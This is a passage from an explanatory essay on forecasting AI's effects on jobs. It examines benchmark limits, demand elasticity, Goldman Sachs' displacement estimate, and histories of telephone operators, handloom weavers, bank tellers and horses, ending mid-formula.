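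The kind of work matters as well. Many GDPval tasks call for documents, spreadsheets or slides, which language models can produce directly. To make an animated advertisement, a model has to operate several programs and check the result for errors, such as a character's face changing between scenes. The standards differ too. A GDPval score is the share of comparisons that a model wins or ties, so it doesn't measure how bad the losing entries were. That matters because a client can't use a building plan that is only half right.

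Models have improved a great deal since then, so neither set of scores describes the models of late 2026. The difference between the tests still matters for job forecasts. GDPval is the better guide to how much of an office worker's day AI could take over, while the Remote Labor Index comes closer to measuring whether a client could do without a freelance animator. Neither test includes much of the conversation in which a client works out what to ask for, so both probably make models look more useful than they would be on the job.

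### From possible to profitable

Thompson names three conditions that must hold before an employer automates a task. The model must be able to do it, it must have the necessary information, and the whole system must be cheaper than the person. A model that could advise patients well can't do so until a clinic gives it access to the patients' private records. Setting up that access may be worth the cost for a hospital group but not for a village surgery.

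Anton Korinek, an economist at Anthropic, makes the same point in NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026). He says that "if the AI can do amazing things but nobody uses it", there will be no economic impact. Estimates of future use vary partly because people count different things. In 2025, specialists on the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030. Korinek and his colleagues describe one future in which AI does 4% of the economy's tasks by that year and another in which it does 12% and mostly replaces workers instead of assisting them, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026). An hour in which someone asks a chatbot to check a letter counts towards the panel's figure but would hardly count as a task that AI has taken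 over.

Even heavy use doesn't raise output in proportion. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) studied their own company in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*. By August, its AI agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Employees produced more code, closed more sales and processed more contracts than before. But for non-technical staff, reading everything their agents wrote would have taken half the working week, so human attention had become the bottleneck. Anthropic is a very unusual employer. Most firms have fewer agents and less practice at using them, and their first bottleneck may be something else, such as paper records.

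Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) reports interviews by the company's economists with people at 58 businesses that use Claude. The most valuable uses often required a business to reorganise roles and workplaces around AI, which takes longer than getting access to it. The interviewees described few layoffs but less hiring. A forecaster who tracks only layoffs would miss the drop in hiring, which can also leave people without work, such as school leavers looking for a first job.

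### What happens when the product gets cheaper?

The bookkeepers in the earlier example now need 30% less labour for each set of accounts. If customers bought as many sets as before, 30% of the work would disappear. But accounts should also become cheaper, so customers may buy more. How much more they buy depends on demand elasticity, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by one percent.

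If the price falls in proportion to the labour, it drops to 0.7 of its old level. Purchases then rise to 0.7^(−e) times their old level, where e is the elasticity. Employment is the labour needed for each set of accounts multiplied by the number of sets:

employment = 0.7 × 0.7^(−e) = 0.7^(1−e) of its old level

With an elasticity of 0.5, employment falls by about 16%. With an elasticity of 1 it doesn't change, and with 1.5 it rises by about 20%. So the same AI, adopted equally widely, can shrink or enlarge an occupation depending on the elasticity.

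This is the best case for the bookkeepers, because it assumes that labour is the only cost and that firms pass on all the savings. Offices, insurance and the AI itself also cost money. If labour makes up 60% of the price and the other costs stay the same, a 30% saving on labour lowers the price by only 18%. The formula becomes 0.7 × 0.82^(−e), and the results are worse:

| Demand elasticity | Employment if the price falls by 30% | Employment if the price falls by 18% |
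|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16% lower | 23% lower |
| 1 | Unchanged | 15% lower |
| 1.5 | 20% higher | 6% lower |

In the second case, the elasticity would have to be about 1.8 to keep employment unchanged. If the firms kept all the savings as profit, the price wouldn't change and employment would fall by 30% whatever the elasticity.

Both versions also hold wages, working hours, customers' incomes and the prices of rival products fixed, and they assume that the elasticity stays the same as the price falls. The last assumption is doubtful for a large price cut. Most companies need one set of annual accounts however cheap it is, which suggests a low elasticity. But thousands of market traders who have never had proper accounts might buy them if the price fell far enough, and nobody knows how many would, because accounts have never been that cheap. Economists can measure customers' response to a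 5% discount far more easily than their response to a 50% one.

A fall in bookkeeping jobs doesn't necessarily reduce total jobs by as much, because customers who pay less for accounts spend the savings on other things, which other people have to make. Forecasts for a whole economy therefore often use a rule drawn from the past instead of the elasticity of each product.

### How Goldman Sachs gets to 9%

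*AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a widely reported October forecast by the investment bank Goldman Sachs. The bank's economist Joseph Briggs expects AI to eventually raise productivity in the US and other developed economies by 15%. He estimates that the transition could displace up to 9% of workers and that slower hiring could reduce employment by another 3%.

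The 9% comes from multiplying a 15% rise in productivity by its estimated effect on job destruction. PYMNTS's *Goldman Sachs Says AI Will Eliminate 15 Million US Jobs* (2026) reports that each 1% rise in productivity due to technology raises the rate of job destruction by 0.5 to 0.6 over the next two years. These must be percentage points, as Miami Herald's *Goldman Sachs sends strong wake-up call to Americans on AI job impact* (2026) reports, because the total would otherwise be far too small. The result is a range of 7.5% to 9%.

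The 15% figure already accounts for ability, exposure and adoption, and the rule already accounts for demand. Briggs therefore has to assume that AI will displace as many workers for each point of productivity as earlier technologies did. He also has to extrapolate well beyond most past cases, since few technologies have raised the productivity of a whole economy by anything like 15% at once. The rule's multiplier is too low if AI replaces people more directly than earlier machines did, and too high if it mostly helps them do their jobs.

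In January, Briggs and his colleague Sarah Dong estimated that AI could automate 25% of all work hours, as Fortune (2026) reported. The 15% rise in output per hour means that the same output takes about 13% fewer hours, so they seem to expect employers to realise only about half of what is technically possible.

Goldman Sachs' *How Will AI Affect the Global Workforce?* (August 2025), by the same two economists, put displacement at 6–7%, with a range of 3% to 14% under other assumptions. The October estimate rose to 9% only because the counting method changed. The productivity forecast was 15% both times, so the increase doesn't show that the bank expects AI to be more powerful. The August estimate used the stock of unemployed workers, meaning how many people are out of work at a given time, while the October one uses the flow of workers out of their jobs. Someone who loses a job in March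 and starts another in April barely affects the stock but counts fully in the flow. Since a change in method alone moved the estimate this much, the October figure needs a range at least as wide as the August one.

For the same reason, 9% displaced doesn't mean 9% unemployed, and the 9% can't be added to the 3% to get 12%. The 9% counts people who have to change jobs at some point, most of whom Briggs expects to find another. The 3% is a reduction in employment because firms hire less. Briggs described the workers in the 9% as people who would be "reallocated to new positions" when he first gave the figure in June, and as "displaced" by October.

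In the US, 9% of workers is about 15 million people. If their job losses were spread evenly over ten years, 1.5 million people, or 0.9% of workers, would lose their jobs each year. If each took a year to find a new job, unemployment would be just under one percentage point higher, which matches what Briggs said on Goldman Sachs' podcast. If the same losses happened over three years, the increase would be about three points. Briggs now expects the losses to cluster in recessions, so the even spread looks optimistic.

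Briggs also thinks new jobs will eventually absorb everyone. The US economy creates about 30 million jobs a year and destroys about 29 million, so creating jobs 5% faster would add 1.5 million a year, exactly enough to absorb the displaced workers. The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't explain why employers would create jobs faster at the right time or hire the people who had lost theirs. Briggs relies on history for that, particularly an estimate that new kinds of work account for about 85% of job growth over the past 80 years. The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu replied on the same podcast that no law of economics makes job creation match job destruction. He expects smaller losses over the next five years, of less than 2–4% of jobs, but he is more pessimistic than Briggs in one respect, because his figure is what remains after counting new jobs.

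### Forecasts built in other ways

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models the steps from AI capability to jobs. Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future* presents the model to the public. It treats a job as a bundle of tasks that AI does not affect, assists with or takes over, plus new tasks that AI creates. Users can enter their own guesses about AI's ability and adoption and see the projected effects on the economy. In the model, when AI automates enough of a person's work, that person has to look for a job in another occupation, which takes time.

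Under modest progress, AI adds less than half a percentage point to economic growth by 2030 and hardly changes unemployment. Under extreme progress, the economy is growing 15.4% a year by 2030, unemployment reaches 11.9%, and the number of people in cognitive occupations is 21.5% lower than in mid-2026. The researchers give no probabilities for these outcomes and leave out recessions and financial crises. Their model is useful for working out what someone who expects very capable AI should believe about jobs, but not for deciding whether to expect it.

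For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute collected predictions from economists, AI specialists and superforecasters, without requiring them to use a common model. The typical respondent expected AI to advance a great deal by 2030 but expected the share of adults in the labour force to fall only slightly, about as much as an ageing population would cause anyway. If AI overtakes people at many kinds of mental and physical work, the economists expected that share to fall from about 62% to about 55% by 2050, with AI responsible for around half of the fall, or some ten million jobs. Respondents could consider things that formulas leave out, such as how voters might react. But nobody can check each step of their reasoning, and the economists may all have learned from the same history.

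The US Bureau of Labor Statistics starts its employment projections from population instead of AI. It projects the size of the labour force, then the output of each industry, and then how many people each industry will need in each occupation. Its staff adjust the projections for particular occupations when they expect technology to affect them. In the projections for 2024 to 2034, total employment grows by 5.2 million, or 3.1%. AI can do much of the work of both customer service representatives and software developers and testers, but employment falls by about 5% in the first group and grows by about 15% in the second. The bureau evidently expects demand for software to grow faster than AI reduces the labour needed to produce it.

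The bureau's 3.1% growth and Goldman's 9% displacement could both come true, because the bureau compares the number of jobs at the beginning and end of a decade and doesn't count how many people have to change jobs in between. But the bureau also assumes full employment in the final year, so its method can't forecast mass unemployment, even if mass unemployment is coming.

The bureau can't project occupations that don't exist yet, whereas Briggs counts on new ones but doesn't have to specify them. PYMNTS reports that the software company Box already has 13 new job categories because of AI, including model evaluators and AI architects. New job titles are easy to create, though, and the forecasts depend on how many people will hold these jobs.

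## What happened to workers in trades that earlier machines displaced?

Briggs relies on history when he predicts that new jobs will absorb the workers AI displaces. Economists have studied three trades closely enough to test that idea: American telephone operators, British handloom weavers, and American bank tellers. People already in these trades when the machines arrived often fared very differently from those who started work later, and employment totals can hide the difference.

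### Telephone operators

Telephone operators connected each call by plugging a wire into a switchboard socket. In 1920, American telephone companies employed about 135,000 operators, most of them young white women born in the United States. About one in seven such women born around 1900 worked as an operator at some point, according to *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024).

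The machine that replaced telephone operators was controlled by a dial on the customer's telephone. Each turn of the dial sent electrical pulses to the exchange, where they moved a series of switches until the two lines connected. Inventors had a working system by the early 1890s, but AT&T, which dominated the industry, didn't begin recommending it to its local companies until 1917. By then the network had become too complicated to run cheaply by hand, because the number of possible connections grows much faster than the number of customers. Going from one thousand customers to two thousand raises the number of possible pairs from about 500,000 to about two million.

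AT&T's telephone system took decades to change to dial service. About 32% of its telephones had dial service by 1930 and 60% by 1940, and the last exchange switched in 1978. But in any one city, the switch itself took only a few minutes, after engineers had spent two or three years preparing for it.

The number of operators in the telephone industry kept rising during the 1920s, reaching 182,000 by 1930, because people were making more calls. By 1940 it had fallen to 153,000. The number who were young, white, American-born women fell much more sharply over that decade, from about 108,000 to 42,000. The remaining work, such as long-distance calls and emergencies, was more complex and went mostly to older, more experienced staff.

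### Why the switching dates matter

The Great Depression destroyed many jobs in the same years, so a fall in employment after 1930 would not show the effect of dial service. Feigenbaum and Gross could separate the two because cities switched to dial at different times. In Massachusetts, Lawrence and Lowell, similar manufacturing towns ten miles apart, switched in December 1924 and March 1939, and Worcester switched in June 1930. A national slump hits all three at once, but any effect of dial service should appear in each city only after it switched.

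The researchers used census records from 1910 to 1940 for 2,845 cities of up to 100,000 people, 261 of which had switched by 1940. They left out larger cities because those usually switched one district at a time. They estimated the effect of the switch by comparing changes in cities that switched with changes in similar cities that did not. For example, if the share of young women with jobs rose three points in a city that switched, from 40% to 43%, and four points in similar cities that did not, from 38% to 42%, the estimated effect would be a loss of one point.

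This comparison is fair only if the cities would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Telephone companies generally switched larger cities to dial first, so Feigenbaum and Gross allowed for differences in population. They also found that young women's employment had been changing at similar rates across cities before the switch. Companies might also have switched where they expected workers to become scarce, which would make the dial look less harmful than it was, but allowing for each city's expected job growth did not change the results.

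After a switch, the number of young operators in a city fell at once by between 50% and 80%.

### What happened to the serving operators

To learn what happened to women already working as operators, Feigenbaum and Gross had to find them in the next census, ten years later. Most historians who link censuses follow only men, because most women changed their surnames when they married. The researchers used FamilySearch, a genealogy website where people building family trees had already matched many of the records. They traced about 27,500 operators this way and compared those whose city had switched with those whose city had not. Where possible, they also compared each operator with working women of similar age and family circumstances in her neighbourhood.

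Without a switch, about a quarter of operators would still have been in the job ten years later. A switch cut that share by about a third. After a switch, operators who had been over 25 at the start were also about 7 percentage points less likely to have any job. The effect on younger operators' employment was smaller and less certain.

Women who kept working were about 10 percentage points more likely than operators in cities that had not switched to have moved to a lower-paying occupation. Their occupations typically paid about 5% less. That figure is based on typical pay in each occupation rather than what each woman earned, so it understates the loss for anyone who started at the bottom of a new occupation.

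These averages look mild for the loss of a whole trade because most operators would have left within ten years anyway, often to marry. The damage fell mainly on the minority who would have stayed. It was serious for them because telephone operation was one of the few jobs that offered women hope of a career.

A 1933 government survey cited by Feigenbaum and Gross describes 78 displaced telephone operators in two cities. A year after the change to dial service, 18 were working for the telephone company again, some in other cities, and 33 had found work with other employers, mostly in shops, in offices or on private switchboards. Many had been unemployed for a time and now earned less.

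### What happened to the young women who came later

Women who reached working age after the switch did better. Feigenbaum and Gross found almost no change in the share of women aged 16 to 25 who had jobs, even though the switch eliminated operator jobs equal to 0.66% of that age group. More of them became secretaries, typists and restaurant workers. Those in their early twenties often found office jobs that paid about as well as operating a switchboard, while teenagers were more likely to wait tables for lower pay.

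This result is encouraging but uncertain. The estimated change in employment is +0.03 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.8 to +0.9. That range just includes a fall as large as the entire loss of operators' jobs. There was also no clear fall in wages, but the data could not rule out a change of 10% in either direction.

The growth of particular occupations is better evidence that the young women found other work. After a switch, the share of those with jobs who did secretarial work rose by 0.5 percentage points, and the share who worked in restaurants rose by 0.8. If the would-be operators had spread across existing occupations in proportion to their size, the share would have risen by about 0.2 points in secretarial work and less than 0.1 in restaurants.

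Feigenbaum and Gross think the new jobs arose because other employers found uses for workers whom the telephone company no longer hired. Most of the extra secretarial jobs were in local industries that had not employed secretaries before. A doctor, for example, might for years have wanted someone to take notes but been unable to compete with the telephone company for staff. Cheaper telephone calls do not explain the new jobs, because companies usually raised their charges when they automated.

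New uses for workers appear only if employers want to expand. In the cities where the Depression was most severe at the start, young women's employment did fall after the switch. The findings also cover a fairly favoured group, since AT&T did not hire Black operators until after 1940. The researchers checked whether white women had pushed others out of office and restaurant jobs, and found no sign of it.

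### Handloom weavers

Earlier machines, used for spinning, had made handloom weaving a good trade. In the 1780s, spinning mills began to produce cheap cotton yarn in huge quantities, which ended home spinning for many women and created a shortage of weavers. Allen (2017), in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, calculates that a good weaver earned about 30% less than a building labourer around 1770, but on average about 35% more between 1793 and 1817. Weavers worked at home with yarn supplied by manufacturers, who paid them by the piece.

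Allen's estimates for British cotton show how the trade grew and then collapsed:

| Year | Share of cloth woven by power | Handloom weavers | Power looms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1780 | None | 37,000 | None |
| 1812 | 1% | 208,000 | 2,400 |
| 1820 | 10% | 240,000 | 14,150 |
| 1832 | 55% | 227,000 | 100,000 |
| 1835 | 71% | 188,000 | 108,894 |
| 1845 | 95% | 60,000 | 225,000 |
| 1860 | 100% | 10,000 | 400,000 |

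Handloom weavers' pay fell long before their numbers did. Their earnings collapsed in the 1820s, yet in 1832, when power looms already wove more than half of all cotton cloth, there were only 5% fewer handloom weavers than in 1820. They had stayed in the trade by accepting lower pay. In 1832, someone counting only lost jobs would have concluded that the power loom had done little harm.

The machines also kept improving. A good handloom weaver averaged 65 passes of the shuttle a minute over the working day. The power loom averaged 35 in 1802, about 76 after 1822, 130 in the 1840s and 200 by 1860. Each improvement lowered the price of cloth, which reduced what manufacturers could afford to pay for weaving by hand. By the middle of the century, building labourers earned three to four times as much as handloom weavers.

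The number of handloom weavers then fell too, by about 11% a year between 1835 and 1845. If people worked for 40 years and nobody new joined, retirement would have reduced the number by only about 2.5% a year, so it cannot explain most of the decline. Allen's figures count weavers but do not follow individuals, so they do not show how many found better work, worse work or none.

### Did high wages bring on the machine?

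Allen argues that the handloom weavers' prosperous years helped to end their trade. William Horrocks's power loom of 1802 was only about half as fast as a good weaver. It could compete because mills ran it for 12 to 14 hours a day and paid the women who worked it less than handloom weavers earned. A separate machine for preparing the yarn also let one woman and an assistant run two looms.

At the high wages of 1800 to 1817, a standard piece of handwoven cloth cost 300 pence. Allen calculates that a power loom could match that cost at 33 passes a minute, just below the speed Horrocks achieved. If weavers had still earned 30% less than building labourers, the same piece would have cost 245 pence, and a power loom would have needed about 70 passes a minute to match it. Looms did not reach that speed until shortly before 1822. Allen doubts that anyone would have paid for so many years of development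 without being able to sell the cloth at a profit.

He supports this with the linen industry of Ulster, in the north of Ireland. Manufacturers there could have used cotton power looms with only minor changes, but in the 1840s they still used handlooms because labour was so cheap. They began to switch in the 1850s, after deaths and emigration during the Famine had pushed up wages. This is good evidence that wages affect when employers adopt an existing machine, but weaker evidence that nobody would have invented the power loom without the weavers' high pay, because inventors may persist with an unprofitable idea. Edmund Cartwright, who worked on power looms before Horrocks, spent about £30,000 on them and never made a profitable one.

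### The weavers who worked the power looms

Bessen (2015), in *Toil and Technology*, uses weaving as an example of automation that increased employment. He writes that power looms removed 98% of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth during the nineteenth century, yet the number of factory weavers rose. Cheaper cloth sold in much greater quantities. Since each yard took a fiftieth of the labour, output had to rise fiftyfold for weaving to employ as many people as before. Lower prices alone probably did not cause such an increase, and growing populations and incomes must have helped.

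Bessen's claim is about factory jobs, which started from almost nothing. Allen's figures give a rough estimate of all weaving jobs in British cotton. If each factory weaver ran two looms, the 250,000 power looms of 1850 needed about 125,000 weavers. Adding the 43,000 people who still wove by hand gives 168,000, compared with nearly 250,000 in 1820. By 1860 the total had recovered to about 210,000. The estimate leaves out assistants and other mill workers, so it may exaggerate the fall. Still, it suggests that factory jobs could multiply for decades without replacing all the handloom jobs lost.

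The new jobs also went largely to different people. Most production workers in the weaving mills were women, whereas Allen describes handloom weaving in its best years as mainly men's work. So a family might have gained a daughter's wage from the mill while the father's earnings collapsed.

The new factory jobs did not pay well at first. Bessen writes that factory wages stagnated for decades, until employers had standardised the technology and the training. Weavers' wages then rose sharply compared with other workers', partly because running several looms at once had become a valuable skill, but this happened late in the nineteenth century, too late to help anyone who had been a skilled handloom weaver in 1820.

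### Bank tellers and cash machines

Bessen also made the bank teller a favourite example among economists. American banks began installing cash machines in the 1970s. According to figures Econlife (2015) took from Bessen's chart, the number of machines rose from 60,000 to 352,000 between 1985 and 2002, while the number of tellers rose from 500,000 to 527,000.

He gives two reasons. Cash machines made branches cheaper to run by reducing the number of tellers the average urban branch needed from 20 in 1988 to 13 in 2004. Banks competing for customers then opened more branches, and the number in urban areas rose by 43%. Tellers also spent less time counting cash and more time getting to know customers and selling them loans and other services, which made each teller more valuable to the bank.

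However, the branch figures imply that the total number of tellers fell by 7% rather than grew, since the number of tellers per branch fell to 65% of its old level while the number of branches rose by 43%. Tellers outside urban areas may have made up the difference, and the two sets of figures cover slightly different years. The evidence therefore supports the claim that cash machines did not destroy tellers' jobs, but not the stronger claim that they created many.

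ATMs were also not the only reason banks opened new branches. *Why ATMs didn't kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did* (Oks, 2026) quotes the economist David Autor as saying that deregulation encouraged banks to open them too. Bessen had no comparison like the one between Lawrence and Lowell, similar places that adopted the machine at different times, so nobody can tell from his figures how many branches would have opened without ATMs.

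### What happened when banking moved to phones

The number of bank tellers began a long decline soon after 2010. Oks counts 332,000 full-time tellers in 2010, 235,000 in 2016 and 164,000 in 2022, a fall of about half. Burning Glass Institute's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller* reports a smaller decline since 2010, of nearly 30%, to just over 340,000 jobs. Much of the difference may be because Oks counts only full-time tellers.

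Oks blames the smartphone, because banking apps gave customers little reason to visit a branch, whereas cash machines did some of a teller's tasks but still brought customers to the bank. The number of branches per person has fallen by nearly 30% since its peak in 2009, and Bank of America closed about 40% of its branches between 2008 and 2025. During the COVID-19 pandemic, as more customers moved online, US banks closed a record 3,324 branches in one year, according to S&P Global.

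Phones were probably not the only cause, though the timing fits. The Richmond Fed (2025) attributes branch closures mainly to how profitable deposits are, which depends on both technology and customers' sensitivity to interest rates. Customers also didn't abandon branches all at once. In a 2016 Federal Reserve survey cited by Metro US, 84% of account holders had spoken to a teller in person during the past year, while only 38% had used mobile banking. By then, according to Oks's count, more than a quarter of full-time teller jobs had disappeared. Many customers may have been visiting once or twice a year instead of every week.

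The Bureau of Labor Statistics projected that the number of bank tellers would fall from 520,000 in 2014 to 480,000 in 2024, a loss of 40,000 jobs. The actual loss was more than four times as large, if the bureau's figures are comparable with the Burning Glass Institute's.

A list of tellers' tasks would have been a poor basis for predicting their employment in either period. In 1985, a forecaster using one would have concluded that cash machines were a serious threat, because handling cash was a large part of the job. Later, a forecaster might have concluded that tellers who mainly advised customers were fairly safe, although their jobs depended on customers continuing to come in.

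### Do the losses wait for a recession?

In an October 2026 analysis reported by Lichtenberg, Briggs of Goldman Sachs tracked the share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerk, secretary, factory machine operator and mechanic. That share held steady while the economy grew and fell sharply in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020. It did not return to its old level afterwards.

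Briggs also examined 25 occupations that past technologies had disrupted. Employment in them fell by an extra 4% over five years for each percentage point that national unemployment rose. If a recession raised unemployment from 4% to 7%, an occupation with 100,000 workers would lose about 12,000 more jobs than if unemployment had stayed steady. Across industries, technology that raised productivity added 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points more to unemployment when the national rate was already rising.

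Two of his colleagues, David Mericle and Pierfrancesco Mei, cite the common explanation that companies use recessions to reorganise and lay off workers in their less productive areas. A manager who could replace some clerks with software may avoid the disruption while business is good, then replace them two years later when profits fall.

Recessions reduce employment in most occupations, so machines may not explain all of the extra 4%. Routine jobs also did not recover their old share, which is stronger evidence of displacement by machines, because jobs lost to an ordinary fall in sales should come back when sales recover. But this could also have other causes, such as factories moving abroad.

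The telephone operators and bank tellers fit the pattern only in part. AT&T invested less in dial equipment during the Depression, so the slump did not speed up automation there. The slump still made the effects of automation worse, because other employers were not hiring the young women the company no longer needed. The number of tellers was about the same in 2010 as in 2007, despite a severe banking crisis, and then fell while the economy recovered. Two trades are too few to disprove a pattern across 25 occupations, but they show that forecasters should not expect every trade to shrink on the same schedule.

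### Speed, demand and who bore the loss

| | Telephone operators | Handloom weavers | Bank tellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Minutes in one city, about 60 years nationally | About 30 years for power looms to go from 5% to 95% of cotton cloth | Stable numbers for decades, then a fall of 30% to 50% after 2010 |
| Demand | Calls did not become cheaper, but other employers hired more young women | Cheaper cloth sold in far greater quantities, but mills wove it | Banks opened more branches, then closed many as customers moved online |
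| Who bore the loss | Mainly operators over 25 | Handloom weavers, first through pay and then through jobs | Probably many people who would have become tellers |

The weavers had decades to adjust but still suffered the worst fall in pay, partly because people kept entering the trade. Their number grew by 32,000 between 1812 and 1820, when power looms were already in use. Joining may have been a reasonable choice, since the early looms were slow and weaving had recently paid well.

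High turnover made a sudden change easier to absorb. AT&T's internal records show turnover among operators of up to 40% a year. At that rate, a company that stopped hiring would lose almost four-fifths of its staff in three years without dismissing anyone. Long-serving operators left less often, which is one reason they were more exposed when the change came.

Growing demand helped the people employers hired next, who might not have been the workers the machine had replaced. Demand for cloth created mill jobs for women but did not restore handloom weavers' pay. The young women who became secretaries instead of telephone operators were hired by doctors, lawyers and other employers outside the telephone industry, so a forecaster who studied only the demand for calls would have missed those jobs.

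Banks seem to have cut teller numbers largely by hiring less. The Burning Glass Institute reports that job advertisements for tellers have fallen by almost two-thirds since 2010, about twice the percentage fall in teller employment. The decline therefore probably affected people who would have become tellers more than those already in the job.

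## Do the histories of displaced trades apply to AI?

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, ended his 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age* with the lamplighter, who lit a town's street lamps by hand. He wrote that many of today's jobs would have looked like a waste of time to people a few hundred years ago, but that nobody now wishes they were a lamplighter. In January 2025 he said that "we always find new jobs", according to Fortune (2025). In *The Gentle Singularity*, published that June, he imagined a subsistence farmer from a thousand years ago who would think many people today have "fake jobs". He hopes the jobs of the far future will look just as fake to us.

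Altman has not set this out as a formal argument, but it seems to need four premises:

1. After earlier machines displaced people, enough new work appeared for most of those who wanted it.
2. It appeared because people kept finding new things to want, and supplying them took human labour.
3. Supplying what people want next will also take human labour, at wages they can live on.
4. The change will be slow enough for workers and employers to adjust.

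If all four premises are true, most people will have work after AI, even though nobody can describe that work today. Historians can check the two premises about the past, but most of the disagreement is about the two predictions.

### How much of today's work is new?

*New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024) tested whether new work has appeared in the United States by tracking additions to the census's index of roughly 30,000 job titles. Americans describe their jobs to the census in their own words, and coders look up each description in the index. When coders repeatedly find a title that fits nothing there, managers add it if it is distinct and common enough. The researchers compared successive editions of the index from 1930 to 2018 and excluded titles that only reworded old ones. For example, the 1970 index was the first to list mental-health counsellors, the 2000 index the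 first to list specialists in artificial intelligence, and the 2010 index the first to list sommeliers.

"New Frontiers: The Origins and Content of New Work, 1940–2018" estimates that about 60% of Americans employed in 2018 worked under job titles added since 1940. The share was 74% among professionals and 46% in production jobs. These figures are approximate because the Census Bureau doesn't count the people who hold each title, so the researchers assume that if 40 of an occupation's 100 titles are new, 40% of its workers hold them. When they checked this method against the full 1940 census, the number of workers in new titles rose with the share of new titles, but less than one for one, so 60% may be too high.

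A new job title also doesn't always mean a new kind of work. Restaurants employed wine waiters long before 2010, but too few for the index to list them separately. Some of the common jobs of 2080 probably already exist but are rare, so future jobs are a little easier to foresee than Altman suggests.

The researchers also traced the origins of new job titles by matching the wording of US patents with occupations. They classed a patent as augmentation if it resembled what an occupation produces, such as a 1999 method for strengthening fingernails, and as automation if it resembled the tasks workers do, such as a 1976 machine for processing mail. New titles appeared where there was more augmentation and where demand was growing, but automation did not predict them. So the machines that replaced people generally did not create the new jobs, and an economy with a lot of automation and little augmentation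 might not produce many.

The new jobs have also become less evenly spread across pay levels. Before 1980, many were middle-paid factory and clerical jobs. Since then, most have been well-paid professional jobs or low-paid service jobs, and people without a college education have mainly moved into the service jobs.

Shorter working weeks, as well as new work, helped keep people employed. Leontief (1979) pointed out in *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* that the average working week in American manufacturing fell from 67 hours in 1870 to 42 in the mid-1940s. At 42 hours a week, it takes about 60% more people to work the same total hours. Altman does not expect AI to shorten the week, and he thinks people will be "much busier" than they expected, as Tangermann (2026) reports in the online magazine Futurism. If he is right, keeping people employed will depend more on new work than it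 did in the past.

### How long did earlier changes take?

The best-known evidence that big technologies spread slowly comes from electricity. *The Dynamo and the Computer*, a 1990 essay by the economic historian Paul David, describes how long American factories took to benefit from it. The first central power stations opened in the early 1880s, but in the early 1920s electric motors still supplied only slightly more than half of the factories' mechanical power.

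In a steam-powered factory, one big engine turned long shafts, and belts carried the power from the shafts to the machines. Owners who only replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor gained little. Owners saved more by giving each machine its own motor, because they could then arrange the machines in the order of the work and use cheaper single-storey buildings. Many waited to make this change until their old factories wore out.

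Customers need to build less to use AI than they did to use the dynamo, and ChatGPT reached hundreds of millions of people within two and a half years of launching. But the businesses that Anthropic's economists interviewed also had to reorganise before they got the most from AI, so David's history still gives some reason to expect a delay. It is hard to say how long the delay would be, because AI might help to plan the reorganisation, which a dynamo could not.

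A slow change can still be hard on the people who live through it. Robert Allen, the historian of the handloom weavers, found that output per worker in Britain rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages (what pay can buy) rose by only 12%. He called this "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of English factory workers in 1845. Wages then grew faster than output per worker for the rest of the century, but someone who started work at 15 in 1790 would already have been 65 when that faster growth began.

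Engels' pause doesn't refute any of the four premises, since most people had work, but it makes the conclusion drawn from them less comforting. Maginative's *Conviction and the Path to The Intelligence Age* makes a similar point about the lamplighter, who was already surrounded by prosperity that would once have seemed unimaginable but had no access to it.

### The horses' side of the story

Leontief, a Nobel laureate in economics, rejected the premise that new wants will always take human labour to supply. He compared workers with horses.

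Railways replaced the stagecoach in nineteenth-century America, but they also created work for horses, which hauled goods to and from the stations. Brynjolfsson and McAfee report in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* that the number of American horses and mules grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million. Albrecht (2026), in *You are not a horse*, puts the peak at 27.3 million in 1920. Then cars and tractors spread, and by 1960 only about three million were left. In 1900, someone could have used sixty years of evidence to argue that machines always create new work for horses.

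Leontief explained the comparison between workers and horses in a 1983 chapter, which the blog Fabius Maximus (2015) reproduces. Early machines replaced muscle but needed people to guide them, so mental work became more valuable and wages rose. Computers are now taking over the mental work. Workers could delay their replacement by accepting lower pay, just as smaller rations of oats could have kept horses in use a little longer. But tractors kept improving, and a horse's rations can only be cut so far.

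In this account, people's growing wants do not protect workers' jobs. Brynjolfsson and McAfee observe that demand for transport grew enormously in the twentieth century, with little effect on the demand for horses.

Leontief's comparison of workers to horses is unfair in some ways. Horse numbers fell largely because owners stopped breeding animals they didn't need, whereas people whom employers don't need would still exist, with low pay or none. People can also own machines, and Leontief himself wrote that they "can reason" and vote. These differences affect whether people would have an income more than whether they would have jobs. American employment kept growing for decades after he wrote, so his forecast was at least premature.

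### What if AI can do the new jobs too?

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) makes Leontief's worry more precise by dividing work into tasks much smaller than those in the government's occupational lists. The seemingly new job of writing prompts for AI models, for example, consists of deciding what you want, asking for it, reading the answer and judging whether to try again, all of which people did before. If new jobs only recombine old tasks, a machine that can already do those tasks could do a new job as soon as someone invents it.

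They rank these tasks by how much computing a machine needs to do them, and assume that machines can do harder ones each year. The results depend mainly on whether there is a hardest task and on how fast the economy accumulates capital (machines, buildings and computers). AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that can do every task a person can.

| Scenario | Tasks that machines take over | Wages |
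|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year, without end | Rise roughly in line with output, which grows about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | All of them within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before machines can do everything |
| Aggressive AGI | All of them within five years | Collapse after about three years |
| Bout of automation | Many at once, leaving a long tail of hard ones | Collapse, then start to recover around year nine |

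Wages can collapse while people still have tasks that no machine can do. With the values Korinek and Suh chose for their simulations, their equations reduce to

wage = 0.5 × [(1 − s) / (s²/K + (1 − s)²)]²

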